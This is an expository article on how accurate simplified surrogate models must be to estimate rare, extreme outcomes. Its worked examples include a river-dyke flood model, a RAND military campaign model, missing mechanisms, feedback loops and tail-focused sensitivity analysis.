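# Fidelity requirements for reduced models used to estimate extreme outcomes, with growth models of AI development as a test case

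## What is a reduced model, and why use one to search many parameter settings?

A reduced model is a simplified substitute for a more detailed model of the same system, and is faster to run. Engineers, climate scientists and military analysts use one when the detailed model takes hours or days per run, or has so many inputs that they can try only a few settings. Forecasters of AI progress use small growth models for similar reasons. People often use reduced models to look for rare but important outcomes, such as a river overtopping its dyke, and to estimate how likely they are. Simplified models are also most prone to error on these outcomes.

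The detailed model takes a lot of computation to run and serves as the reference. Its substitutes have many names. *A review of surrogate models and their application to groundwater modeling* (Asher, Croke and colleagues) lists metamodels, emulators, proxy models, lower-fidelity models and response surfaces, and engineers mostly say "surrogate". "Reduced model" can refer to any of them.

### A river and a dyke

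*A flood model* is a standard teaching example from the documentation of OpenTURNS, a software library for uncertainty calculations. In the example, an industrial site lies behind a dyke and floods in any year when the river rises above the top of the dyke.

A detailed model of such a flood solves the shallow-water equations, which give the depth and velocity of the water at each point and each moment. *Evaluation of Performance Measures for Qualifying Flood Models with Satellite Observations* (2024) describes one for a stretch of river in south-west France. The inflow varies over time, and the friction of the ground differs from one type of land use to the next. The teaching example makes drastic assumptions instead: a steady flow, the same everywhere, in a wide rectangular channel. The equations then collapse into one line:

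H = (Q / (K · B · √s))^0.6

H is the depth of the water in metres, Q is the year's highest flow in cubic metres per second, B is the width of the river in metres, and s is the slope of its bed. K is the Strickler coefficient, which is higher when the bed causes less friction. For a river 300 metres wide that falls 5 metres over 5 kilometres, with K at 30 and a flow of 1,013 cubic metres per second, the depth is 2.1 metres.

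*Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues, 2012) treats four inputs as random: next year's highest flow, the friction coefficient and the level of the riverbed at each end. The parameter space is the set of all combinations of values these inputs can take. The top of the dyke is 58 metres above sea level and the riverbed is at about 50, so the river floods when the water is more than roughly 8 metres deep. The probability of a flood is a tail probability, which is the probability that an output passes an extreme threshold.

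The threshold surface is the set of parameter values at which the water stands exactly level with the top of the dyke. It separates the inputs that cause a flood from those that do not. With the bed levels at their central values, it becomes a straight line, Q = 304 × K. On a bed of average friction (K = 30), a flood therefore needs a flow of about 9,100, which the assumed distribution produces about once in two million years. On a rougher bed with K = 10, a flow of about 3,040 is enough, and the river reaches that about once in 38 years. Floods in this model come mostly from an unusually rough bed and a high flow in the same year.

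### Emulators and mechanistic reduced models

The flood formula is a mechanistic reduced model, which means it keeps some of the detailed model's causal structure and drops or merges the rest. Slope still speeds the water up and friction still slows it down, so an engineer can use the formula to work out how a rougher bed would change the flow and why.

Merging a detail into a broader variable is safer than dropping it. Davis and Bigelow (2003) illustrate this with the radar equation in *Motivated Metamodels*, a study for the US Air Force. The equation gives the distance at which a radar detects a target from the transmitter's power, the antennas' gain and the target's "effective cross-section". The target's shape enters the equation through the effective cross-section rather than as its own variable, so an analyst can cover every shape by varying that one number. If the model's builders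 had absorbed the cross-section into a constant, analysts could not have seen that a major factor was involved.

An emulator is a reduced model fitted only to the inputs and outputs of the detailed model. The analyst runs the detailed model at a limited number of settings, then fits a function that predicts the output at other settings. The function may be a polynomial, a neural network or a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a statistical method whose predictions match the known runs exactly. The National Research Council's *Emulation, Reduced-Order Modeling, and Forward Propagation* (2012) explains that a Gaussian process also supplies an error band, which has zero width at the known runs and widens with distance from them.

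That widening matters for extremes. Asher and colleagues do not expect fitted surrogates to perform well far from their training runs, and they report that substitutes with simplified physics hold up better there. If an analyst trained an emulator on 200 runs drawn at random from the flood inputs, and the flood probability were near one in a thousand, there would be about a five-in-six chance that none of the runs would be a flood, in which case the emulator would have to extrapolate to floods. The analyst could deliberately place training runs near the flood threshold, but would first have to find out roughly where it lies.

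Some methods fall between the two families. Projection methods keep the governing equations but solve them only for a few dominant patterns, which the analyst often extracts from trial runs. Davis and Bigelow recommend another mixture, in which the analyst bases the form of the equation on an understanding of cause and effect and estimates the coefficients statistically.

### Why rare outcomes are expensive

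The simplest way to estimate a tail probability is Monte Carlo sampling. The analyst draws a value for each input from its distribution, runs the model, records whether the output passes the threshold, and repeats. The estimate is the share of runs that pass. Lemaître and colleagues ran the flood formula 100,000 times and got 86 floods, for an estimated probability of 0.00086, or one flood in about 1,160 years.

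Random sampling works well with many inputs because its accuracy depends on how many runs produce the extreme outcome, not on the number of inputs. By contrast, a grid with ten values for each of the eight inputs in the OpenTURNS version would take 100 million runs. For a true probability P and N random runs, the standard error of the estimate is √(P(1−P)/N). When P is small, that error as a fraction of P is about one divided by the square root of the number of extreme samples. The 86 floods therefore give a standard error of about 11 percent of P, and ten would give about 32 percent.

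*Evaluation of failure probability via surrogate models* (Li and Xiu, 2010) cites a rule of thumb that a reasonably accurate estimate needs at least ten extreme samples. This is a lenient standard, because if ten turn up, the 95 percent confidence interval for the expected number still runs from about 5 to 18. Even so, the number of model runs needed to meet it rises quickly as extreme outcomes become rarer.

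| Tail probability | Runs for ten extreme samples | At one hour per run | At one millisecond per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 6 weeks | 1 second |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 14 months | 10 seconds |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 114 years | 17 minutes |

A thousand processors working in parallel would cut the 114 years to six weeks, but any change to the model would mean starting again. Stopping early does not help much either, because if 1,000 runs produce no extreme outcome, the true probability could still be as high as about 1 in 330.

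Some methods need fewer model runs than plain Monte Carlo. Importance sampling draws more often from the dangerous part of the parameter space and corrects for this with weights. The First Order Reliability Method uses no random sampling. It searches for the most probable point on the threshold surface and replaces the surface with a flat plane there. On the flood problem it needed only 52 evaluations, and the point it found corresponds to a flow of about 2,760 on a bed with K just under 10. Its estimate of 0.00058 was a third below the Monte Carlo figure. That gap is about three times the sampling error, so the flat plane probably accounts for most of it. Li and Xiu judge that, for complex systems, even the improved sampling methods usually need more runs than are practical, which is the reason to sample a reduced model instead.

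### Exploratory modelling

Runs that take little computation also allow a different kind of study. In *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, a note for the US Army from the research institute RAND, Bankes (1992) asked why some very large computer models succeed and others fail. He argued that simulations of wind tunnels and nuclear explosions had worked because researchers could check their predictions by experiment. Combat models can't be checked this way because nobody can stage a world war several times. Adding detail does not solve this problem, and it makes the program too slow and too opaque to run more than a few times.

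His alternative was exploratory modelling, which treats each run as a computational experiment showing what follows from one set of assumptions, rather than as a forecast. The analyst tries many sets of assumptions, and sometimes several models, to find conclusions that hold across all the plausible ones or critical cases that would change a decision. Bankes proposed using quick, coarse models to find the critical cases and slower, detailed ones to examine them. He developed the distinction for a wider readership in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), published in *Operations Research*. Later practitioners applied the idea to what Auping, Kwakkel and Thissen, in *Better Robustly Right than Accurately Wrong*, call deep uncertainty, where experts disagree about the right model as well as the probabilities of its inputs.

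Davis and Bigelow find that exploring many parameter settings works best when a model covers the whole problem with only 3 to 12 variables. Varying a few inputs of a large model while holding hundreds fixed is no substitute, because the effects of changing the fixed inputs remain unknown. They give the example of the Gulf War of 1990–91, when American forces deployed much more slowly than earlier studies had anticipated. Those studies had assumed different decisions and underestimated congestion at a few airfields.

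An exploratory study can show which parameter settings produce extreme outcomes, but estimating how probable those outcomes are also requires a probability distribution over the inputs. Suppose an analyst spreads runs evenly across the plausible ranges and a tenth of them turn out extreme. The probability of an extreme outcome is one in ten only if every setting is equally likely.

### Three sources of error in a tail estimate

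A million cheap runs make the sampling error small. Three other errors stay as large as they were.

A reduced model may differ from the detailed one, and analysts can measure the difference with a matched-input test, in which they run both models on the same inputs and compare the outputs case by case. For a tail probability, the two models have to agree on which inputs produce outputs past the threshold, and Li and Xiu show that a surrogate with a tiny average error can fail at this. The test requires a detailed model, which an analyst who builds a small model from scratch may not have.

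The detailed model may in turn differ from the world. The National Research Council calls it "a reduced-order model of reality". The shallow-water equations, for instance, average the water's velocity over its depth. Some of the error may come from wrong parameter values, and modellers can reduce that part by calibration. Kennedy and O'Hagan's *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* defines calibration as adjusting the parameters to fit observed data. The rest is structural error, which comes from missing or wrong mechanisms, and no choice of parameter values removes it. For example, if debris jams under a bridge and water backs up behind it, a model without debris will miss the flood.

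A model can fit past data well even if its parameter values are wrong. In the flood formula, depth depends on friction and slope only through the product K · √s, so a rough, steep bed and a smooth, gentle one can give the same depth. OpenTURNS points out that infinitely many pairs of friction and slope values therefore fit the same observations equally well.

The remaining source of error is the assumed distribution of the inputs, which has a large effect in the flood example. In the OpenTURNS version with a higher dyke, 7 to 9 metres above the river bank, the probability of a flood is 0.000076. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) uses the same river and dyke with nearly the same distributions, but allows no flow above 3,000 and no friction coefficient below 15. Each limit excludes only about 3 percent of the values. With both in place, however, the water reaches at most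 58.3 metres above sea level and the top of the dyke is never below 62, so the probability of a flood is zero. Lemaître and colleagues note that the input values that lead to a failure usually come from the tails of their distributions, where data are scarcest, and they ask what happens if an analyst has modelled those tails badly.

Agreement between the reduced and detailed models settles only the first of these matters. An emulator that reproduced the flood formula perfectly would pass every matched-input test, but it would still give 0.000076 with one set of distributions and zero with the other, and would leave out the debris under the bridge in both cases.

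## Why can a model that is right on average be wrong about extreme outcomes?

A reduced model can be very close to the detailed one everywhere and still give the wrong tail probability, if its small errors move the outputs for many inputs across the threshold. Even large errors on most inputs don't change the estimate if the outputs stay on the correct side of the threshold. Li and Xiu constructed two examples to show how much a model's overall accuracy can differ from the accuracy of its tail probability.

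### Surrogates that converge to the wrong answer

In both examples, a system fails when a function g of its random inputs drops below zero. In the first, g is zero for every input, so the system never fails. Li and Xiu use the constant −1/N as the surrogate for g. As N grows, its error approaches zero at every input at once (uniform convergence), which is a stricter standard than a small average error. But −1/N is below zero for every N, so the surrogate always gives a failure probability of 1 instead of 0. If the surrogate is a tiny sine wave instead, the estimated probability is about 1/2.

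The other example uses a more realistic surrogate. The input is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and g is −1 on the left half and 0 on the right half, so the failure probability is 1/2. Li and Xiu approximate this step with a series of Legendre polynomials, a standard family for building emulators. The mean squared error falls to zero as they add terms, but a polynomial cannot reproduce a jump exactly, so the approximation ripples on both sides of the step. On the left half it ripples around −1 and is still negative, so the failure estimate there is correct. On the right half it ripples around 0 and is negative about half the time, which wrongly counts as failure. The surrogate's failure probability is therefore about 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, however many terms the series has.

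The jump causes the ripples, but they cause an error of 1/4 only because half of all inputs give a value exactly on the threshold. If failure meant a value below −0.25, the same polynomials would work, because with enough terms, errors that large occur only in a narrow strip around the jump, and the strip shrinks as the series grows.

Analysts can easily create such a pile-up by accident. In the flood example, suppose an analyst fitted an emulator to the depth of water on the industrial site rather than to the level of the river. That depth is exactly zero in more than 99.9 percent of years, and any value above zero counts as a flood. An emulator whose predictions fell a millimetre above or below zero could predict a flood every other year. Fitting the river's level relative to the top of the dyke avoids the problem, because that quantity varies smoothly through the threshold.

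### Counting the disagreements

A simple inequality shows when average accuracy is enough. Suppose an analyst runs both models on the same random inputs. A miss is an input for which only the detailed model's output is extreme, and a false alarm is one for which only the reduced model's output is. The detailed model's tail probability is the probability that both outputs are extreme plus the probability of a miss. The reduced model's is the same first term plus the probability of a false alarm. Subtracting one from the other gives

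P(detailed) − P(reduced) = P(miss) − P(false alarm)

and therefore

|P(detailed) − P(reduced)| ≤ P(miss) + P(false alarm).

The error in a reduced model's tail probability is at most the probability that the reduced and full models fall on different sides of the threshold. *Error analysis for probabilities of rare events with approximate models* (Wagner, Latz and colleagues, 2020) starts from this inequality. The error equals this bound when the disagreements are all misses or all false alarms. When misses and false alarms cancel, the reduced model gives the right probability but predicts extreme outcomes for the wrong inputs, which would mislead anyone using it to find out which settings are dangerous.

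The two models also classify an outcome differently only if the reduced model's error is at least as large as the distance between the detailed model's output and the threshold, as Gao and Karniadakis (2026) point out in *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation*. If the detailed model puts the river three metres below the top of the dyke, the reduced model can be wrong by two metres without changing the classification. If the river is two centimetres below the top, an upward error of three centimetres makes the reduced model predict a flood that the detailed model does not. *mfEGRA* (2019) therefore recommends refining a surrogate around the threshold surface, even if this makes it less accurate elsewhere.

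If the reduced model's error never exceeds some small amount ε, the two models can disagree about whether an outcome crosses the threshold only when the detailed model's output lies within ε of it. If the outputs are spread smoothly, the probability of this is about 2ε times the probability density at the threshold, and it shrinks to zero along with ε. It doesn't shrink to zero in Li and Xiu's counterexamples, because there the output has a nonzero probability of being exactly at the threshold. Li and Stinis (2015), in *Efficient failure probability calculation through mesh refinement*, call direct sampling of a surrogate "fundamentally flawed", which is too strong for a smooth problem with a uniformly accurate surrogate.

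Often, though, an analyst knows only that the average squared error is small. Sagiv (2021), in *Spectral convergence of probability densities for forward problems in uncertainty quantification*, explains that as the mean squared error goes to zero, so does the total area between the two models' cumulative distribution curves. The tail probabilities are then right on average across all thresholds, but they may still be wrong at the threshold the analyst cares about.

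An error of 0.01 in an estimated probability hardly matters when the true probability is 0.5, but for a rare event with probability 0.001 it is ten times the true value. Wagner and colleagues say that a bound on the absolute error is of limited interest for this reason, and they derive a bound on the relative error for a linear model with normally distributed inputs. That bound loosens as the threshold moves further from the mean. For example, if the true output has a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and the reduced model's output is always 0.1 too high, the reduced model overstates the probability of exceeding 0 by 8 percent, of exceeding 3 by 38 percent, and of exceeding 5 by 67 percent.

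Gaymann, Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation*, measured this kind of deterioration on a physical model. They simulated the chemistry behind the shock wave of a spacecraft entering the atmosphere of Saturn's moon Titan. The simulation was fast enough to run ten million times, so they knew the correct probabilities. They fitted a polynomial surrogate to 70 runs. For a threshold that 1 percent of runs pass, the surrogate gave 1.03 percent. For a threshold that 0.1 percent pass, it gave 0.15 percent, which is about 50 percent too high. None of the 70 training runs had passed that second threshold. Adding 56 runs near it brought the error below 1 percent.

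Where training runs are placed matters more than how many there are. Gao and Karniadakis tested this on a function with four separate failure regions and a failure probability of about 1.2 in a million. When they chose new runs close to the estimated threshold surface and well apart from each other, about 190 runs gave an estimate within 3 percent of the true value. Choosing new runs at random from the same kind of candidate pool gave an estimate 39 percent too low, even with about 210 runs.

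### A missing mechanism

As well as fitting the detailed model imperfectly, a mechanistic reduced model can leave out a cause of variation entirely, and then its outputs vary too little.

Suppose the detailed model's output has a standard normal distribution and is the sum of two independent parts. The reduced model exactly reproduces the first part, which accounts for 81 percent of the variance, and drops the second, which averages zero and accounts for the other 19 percent. The reduced output is then also normal, with the correct mean and median of 0, but its standard deviation is 0.9 (the square root of 0.81) instead of 1. The tail probabilities follow from the normal distribution, which is why Merritt, Alexanderian and Gremaud (2021) use a sum of independent normal variables as a test problem in *Global sensitivity analysis of rare event probabilities*.

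| Threshold | Detailed model exceeds it | Reduced model exceeds it | Understated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 in 6.3 | 1 in 7.5 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 76 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 2,330 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 72 million | 21 |

For high thresholds t the factor is roughly 1.1 × exp(0.117 t²), so it keeps growing without limit.

Both parts usually contribute to an extreme outcome. When the detailed output is 5, the retained part contributes 4.05 on average and the dropped part 0.95, even though the dropped part averages zero over all runs. The retained part then needs to be 4.5 of its own standard deviations above its mean, whereas in the reduced model it has to reach 5 alone, which takes 5.6.

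Weather forecasts show the same pattern when their spread is too narrow, whatever the cause. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of heat over global land areas with what happened in 2022. It included the physics-based ensemble of the European weather centre ECMWF, which runs its model many times from slightly different starting conditions. Temperatures above the local 90th percentile occurred 1.14 times as often as the raw ensemble predicted three days ahead, and temperatures above the local record occurred 1.48 times as often. The ensemble's spread was too small, and it underestimated the frequency of heat by more at the higher threshold, as in the table. Two AI models that output a range of possible forecasts did much better, with record heat occurring 0.94 to 0.97 times as often as they predicted.

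Wessel and colleagues also explain why many earlier AI weather models underestimate extremes. Their developers trained them to minimise mean squared error, and the forecast that does this is the average of all the outcomes that remain possible, which removes spread. The reduced model in the table loses spread in the same way. Its output is the average of the detailed output given the part it retains, and no other function of that part has a lower mean squared error.

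### What the usual scores hide

*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) lists mean squared error and its square root among the common scores for surrogates. The root-mean-square error is the typical size of the gap between the two models' outputs. R-squared rescales the mean squared error so that a perfect match scores 1. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the detailed model's output. In the example above, the root-mean-square error is 0.44 and R-squared is 0.81.

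Neither score determines the error in the tail. If the dropped part carried only 1 percent of the variance and was normal like the rest, R-squared would be 0.99 and the reduced model would understate the probability of exceeding 5 by about 12 percent. Suppose instead that the rest of the output is standard normal and the dropped mechanism acts in only one run in 10,000, as a debris jam under a bridge might, adding 10 units when it does. The mechanism still carries about 1 percent of the variance, so R-squared is still 0.99. But the detailed model exceeds 5 about once in 10,000 runs and the reduced model once in 3.5 million, so the reduced model understates the probability by a factor of about 350.

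Even a higher R-squared doesn't ensure that a reduced model gets extreme outcomes right. Suppose the full model's output follows a standard normal distribution, and the reduced model matches it exactly up to 3 but returns 3 for anything higher. The reduced model has an R-squared of 0.9998, yet it gives zero probability of exceeding 3. Runs above 3 barely affect the average error because they are rare and most are only slightly above 3.

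Correcting a model's tail probabilities can lower its R-squared. Adding random noise with a variance of 0.19 to the reduced model in the table would make every tail probability exactly right. But R-squared would fall from 0.81 to 0.62, because the noise would not match the missing mechanism's effect in each run. An analyst who chose between the two versions by R-squared would therefore pick the one that understates the risk.

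*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* also argues that accuracy matters most in regions with high probability mass. This works for estimating a mean, but extreme outcomes come mostly from regions with very little mass. Merritt and colleagues report that surrogates typically fail to capture the tail. *Multiphysics Modeling of Thermo-Viscoelastic Damage in Functionally Graded Abradable Coatings* (2026) describes a surrogate that fits closely over most of the output's range but has its largest errors in the upper tail. The paper therefore uses the surrogate to screen inputs and estimates the tail probability by sampling the model itself, where 61 of 800 runs exceeded the threshold.

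An average score is just as weak a guide when someone searches for the most extreme setting. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) compares two surrogates used to pick the best design from a list. One has errors everywhere but still ranks the best design first. The other is exact except for one worthless design, which it ranks first. An average over a long list would favour the second surrogate, even though using it means choosing the worst design. Searching more settings also makes it more likely that the top-ranked setting is there because of an error. If the errors average zero, have a typical size σ and are no more prone to extremes than a normal distribution, the average overestimate at the chosen setting can be up to σ√(2 ln(N+1)) for N settings, or 5.3σ for a million settings.

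One alternative is to score only the tail. *Stochastic Emulation using Generalized Stratified Sampling for Performance-Based Risk Optimization of Structures* (2026) compares the two models' quantiles above a chosen level and averages the squared differences. This score would reveal both the missing 19 percent and the model that stops at 3. But it compares distributions rather than individual runs, so a reduced model would still pass if its misses and false alarms cancelled out.

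## Which mechanisms must a reduced model keep?

A modeller can safely leave out a mechanism if removing it moves few inputs across the threshold for an extreme outcome, compared with the number already beyond it. Suppose one input in 1,000 produces an extreme outcome. If removing a mechanism moves one input in 100,000 across the threshold, then by the inequality for misses and false alarms, the tail probability changes by at most 1 percent of its value. If removing it moves one input in 500, the estimate could triple.

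Which mechanisms a reduced model must keep depends on the threshold that defines an extreme outcome. In *New sensitivity analysis subordinated to a contrast*, Fort, Klein and Rachdi (2013) consider an output that is the sum of two independent inputs. One follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so it is never negative. The other has the mirror-image distribution, so it is never positive and has mean −1. Each accounts for half of the variance. Fixing the negative input at its mean reduces the probability of exceeding any positive threshold by 26 percent. Fixing the positive input instead prevents the output from exceeding 1, so the probability of exceeding 2 falls from about 1 in 15 to zero. For very low outputs, the roles are reversed. The paper's proposed sensitivity index for the 99th percentile is about 0.80 for the positive input and 0.06 for the negative one.

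### The RAND experiment

Davis and Bigelow tested how much causal structure a reduced model needs by simplifying EXHALT-CF, a military model in which an invading army, Red, drives towards an objective 600 kilometres away. The defender, Blue, attacks Red's armoured vehicles with aircraft and other long-range weapons. Red stops when it reaches the objective or when Blue has destroyed enough vehicles. Blue's forces grow daily until the region can hold no more, and they can't attack at full strength until they have suppressed Red's air defences. Blue also chooses the better of two weapon types and attacks either the whole column or only its leading edge, whichever works better.

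Davis and Bigelow varied 25 inputs at random and ran the model 1,000 times. Red reached its objective in 421 runs and gained no ground in 31. They then built four reduced models of the distance Red advances, adding more theory each time.

The first model was an ordinary linear regression, which kept 14 of the 25 inputs. The next was still a weighted sum, but it merged inputs into composite variables and had ten variables in total. For example, the number of vehicles Blue must destroy is the number of Red divisions, times the vehicles per division, times the share that must be lost before Red stops.

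For their third model they worked out roughly how the battle unfolds. If Blue attacks the whole column, Red advances at a constant speed until Blue has done enough damage:

distance ≈ speed × (Blue's wait − Red's delay + shooter-days needed / average number of shooters)

A shooter-day is one shooter operating for one day. Davis and Bigelow wrote a similar formula for the leading-edge strategy, used regression to adjust the weight of each term, and took the smaller of the two distances. Their last model replaced the average number of shooters with an exact calculation of how Blue's forces build up.

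| Reduced model | Variables | Root-mean-square error | Missed cases of Red reaching its objective | Missed cases of no advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 14 | 140 km | 92% | 52% |
| Composite variables | 10 | 84 km | 32% | 68% |
| Approximate battle formula | 5 | 30 km | 1% | 42% |
| Exact build-up of forces | 5 | 8 km | 1% | 3% |

In 92 percent of the runs where Red reached the objective, the linear regression had predicted that Blue would stop Red short of it. Yet the regression's R-squared was about 0.6 on the runs used to fit it, which Davis and Bigelow say is often considered fairly good.

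The last two rows show that the detail a model needs depends on the threshold. Calculating the build-up of forces exactly cut the missed cases of no advance from 42 percent to 3 percent, but the missed cases of Red reaching its objective stayed at 1 percent. An analyst who cared only about cases of Red reaching its objective could have left the exact calculation out.

Davis and Bigelow found that some of the simple theory they added barely reduced the average error, and that composite variables helped less than they had expected. Some purely statistical tricks also gave quite accurate models. They concluded that theory was valuable mainly because it made the model explainable, stopped it from treating essential components as interchangeable, and gave a better ranking of which inputs matter. In the sequence above, however, the average error also fell sharply.

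The experiment is limited as evidence about rare events because Red reached its objective in 42 percent of runs. Davis and Bigelow do not report how often a reduced model wrongly predicted that Red would succeed. They also knew the detailed model well, compared their theory with a deliberately simple statistical baseline, and tested each model on the same runs they had fitted it to.

### Critical components and branches

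Davis and Bigelow recommend identifying a system's critical components first. A component is critical if its failure alone makes the whole system fail. For example, a Blue force trying to stop Red's advance early needs a prompt start, enough shooters and effective weapons. If Red covers 60 kilometres a day and Blue starts shooting three days after Red sets off, an attack on the whole column can't stop Red before 180 kilometres, however good the weapons are.

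The linear regression implies a trade-off that doesn't exist. In that model, each extra vehicle destroyed per shooter-day shortens Red's advance by 21 kilometres, and each extra day spent suppressing air defences lengthens it by 31. Destroying seven more vehicles per shooter-day would therefore offset about five extra days of suppressing air defences.

A smaller example shows why this happens. Suppose a system has two components, X and Y, each equally likely to take any value from 0 (broken) to 1 (perfect), and its output is X times Y. The best-fitting weighted sum is X/2 + Y/2 − 1/4, which has an R-squared of 0.86.

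| X | Y | Product | Minimum | Additive fit to the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

The additive fit gives a system with one broken component the same score as one with two mediocre components. If the system fails when its output is below 0.1, the fit misses 30 percent of the failures. In every missed failure, one component is below 0.2 and the other is above 0.5. The fit also never exceeds 0.75, although the true output does in 3.4 percent of cases.

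In a product, doubling one component still makes up for halving the other, but nothing makes up for a zero. With a minimum, only the weaker component counts. A sum can also work if none of its terms can be negative. The battle formula adds the time Blue waits to the time it spends shooting. Better weapons shorten the shooting time but can't make it negative, so they can't cancel out a late start.

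Many detailed models contain branches, where the output is the smaller or larger of two results. Suppose a driver always takes the faster of two roads, which take two and five hours. Cutting the slower road's time to four hours would save the driver no time, but a regression over many trips would predict some saving. The model with composite variables made the same error, implying that improving the strategy Blue rejected would shorten Red's advance. Davis and Bigelow corrected this by fitting each strategy separately and taking the minimum.

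Composite variables also protect against dropping inputs that matter. The number of vehicles Blue must destroy is the product of three inputs, so all three matter equally. The regression kept the number of divisions and dropped the other two only because they varied less in the sample. It also kept Blue's initial number of shooters but dropped its losses to air defences, although one more shooter has exactly the same effect as one fewer loss. Such a model goes wrong when inputs vary more widely than they did in the sample. If all three inputs to the vehicle count are 50 percent above average, the count is 3.4 times its usual value, but a model that varies only one of them gives 1.5 times.

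Davis and Bigelow also warn that a reduced model can miss failures in obscure corners of the parameter space. They plot an output that is about 10 almost everywhere but falls close to zero when two inputs are both small. A plane fitted to it would range from about 9 to 11 and miss the drop. If that corner holds 1 percent of the input combinations and the inputs are random, the plane misses a 1 percent risk. But an enemy who can choose the inputs will aim for that corner, which makes failure likely. They therefore advise modellers to work out an opponent's best moves before deciding where to run the detailed model.

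### Loops, delays, ceilings and shared causes

Feedback loops can turn moderate inputs into extreme outputs. If each person with a disease infects g others on average, and g is below 1, one imported case leads to an average of 1/(1 − g) cases in all. That is 2 cases when g is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 20 when it is 0.95. A modeller who replaced the loop with a fixed multiplier of 2 would be right when g is 0.5 but would never predict a large outbreak.

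Negative feedback loops, which push back against change, can matter too. *The supremum principle selects simple, transferable models* (Petrie, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) studies a signalling pathway that makes animal cells divide. When the model includes a negative feedback loop, the level of a key protein repeatedly spikes and falls back. Without the loop, the level rises once and settles at a new value, so the model can't predict the spikes.

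Delays have more effect the faster something grows. Suppose a quantity grows in monthly rounds for a year. At 10 percent per round it ends up 3.1 times as large, and if it doubles each round it ends up 4,096 times as large. If a delay stretches each round to a month and a half, those multiples fall to 2.1 and 256. A model that leaves out the delay therefore overstates the final size by about half in the slow case and by a factor of 16 in the fast case.

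Modellers easily overlook ceilings because ordinary runs never reach them. Suppose a reservoir upstream of a town can hold 50 million cubic metres of floodwater, and a typical flood brings 20 million. A model that assumes unlimited storage correctly predicts that none of this water reaches the town. It still predicts none when a flood brings 80 million cubic metres, although 30 million then reach the town. In other systems, a ceiling makes extreme outcomes less likely, as when an epidemic runs out of people to infect.

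A shared cause can make several inputs extreme at once. Suppose two pumps each fail on 1 percent of days. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail on one day in 10,000. But if half of each pump's failures come from storms that disable both, they fail together on about one day in 200. A model that draws the two failures separately would underestimate the rate of joint failure by a factor of about 50, even if it matched each pump's own failure rate.

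### Ablation tests

An ablation test is the most direct way to find out whether a mechanism matters. The analyst removes one mechanism from the detailed model, leaves the rest unchanged and recalculates the tail probability. This is easy in some models, such as EXHALT-CF, which has eight switches that turn features on or off.

The analyst can also remove the variation in an input. In the flood example, holding the bed's friction and levels at their central values changes the estimate from one flood in about 1,160 years to one in about two million years, which would make the dyke seem almost perfectly safe.

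The result of deleting a mechanism depends on what replaces it. Deletion usually shifts the average output as well as its spread, so if the reduced model will use a constant in the mechanism's place, the test should use the same constant. The analyst should also run both versions on the same inputs and count how many cases become extreme and how many stop being extreme. Rerunning only the extreme cases takes less computation, but it misses the new ones that appear when the analyst removes a protective mechanism, such as a reservoir in a flood model.

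Removing one mechanism at a time can also miss mechanisms that back each other up. Suppose an air force's airfields can support at most 300 aircraft and its fuel supply at most 310. Removing only one limit from the model changes almost nothing, since the other still applies, but removing both allows thousands of aircraft. The analyst therefore has to test the final combination of cuts as well as each cut alone.

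The main obstacle to testing which mechanisms matter is the number of runs required. If the tail probability is 1 in 1,000, each version of the detailed model needs about 10,000 runs to produce ten extreme cases. Testing ten mechanisms takes eleven versions (the full model and one for each mechanism), or about 110,000 runs in total. Sensitivity analysis can first narrow the list of mechanisms to test.

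### Sensitivity analysis of the tail

The usual measure of an input's importance is its Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For an output Y and an input X, it is

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

The numerator measures how much the average output changes as X changes, so S is the share of the output's variance that X explains alone. A "total" version adds the variance that X explains in combination with other inputs.

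Both versions describe the whole range of outputs. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, warn that such an analysis may be uninformative about failures. The solution is to replace Y with a variable that is 1 when the output passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. Raguet and Marrel (2018), in *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures*, call this target sensitivity analysis. They distinguish it from conditional sensitivity analysis, which measures what affects the output once it is already past the threshold. Target analysis is the right kind for deciding which mechanisms to drop, because a tail probability depends only on which inputs put the output past the threshold.

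Even a target index can mislead if the analyst uses the first-order version instead of the total. Suppose a cellar floods only when two independent pumps both fail, and each has a 1 percent chance of failing. The first-order index, which measures each pump alone, is only about 0.01, because one pump's failure rarely causes a flood. The total index, which also includes interactions between the pumps, is 0.99 for each. An analyst who dropped inputs with low first-order indices would drop both pumps, and the model would never predict a flood.

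Unfortunately, the misleading first-order indices are easier to estimate than total indices. *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023) explains that a single rare-event calculation can produce first-order indices as a by-product. It adds that calculating total indices the same way requires estimating a probability density over all the inputs but one, which is practical only when there are few inputs.

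An older, simpler method would have identified the pumps as important. Raguet and Marrel trace it to Spear and Hornberger's 1980 work in environmental science. The analyst separates extreme runs from ordinary ones and compares the distribution of each input in the two groups. The pumps would stand out because each failed in every flood but in only about 1 percent of the other runs. However, the method misses some combinations of inputs. If a pipe bursts whenever exactly one of two valves is open, and each valve is open half the time, then each valve is open in half of the bursts and half of the other runs.

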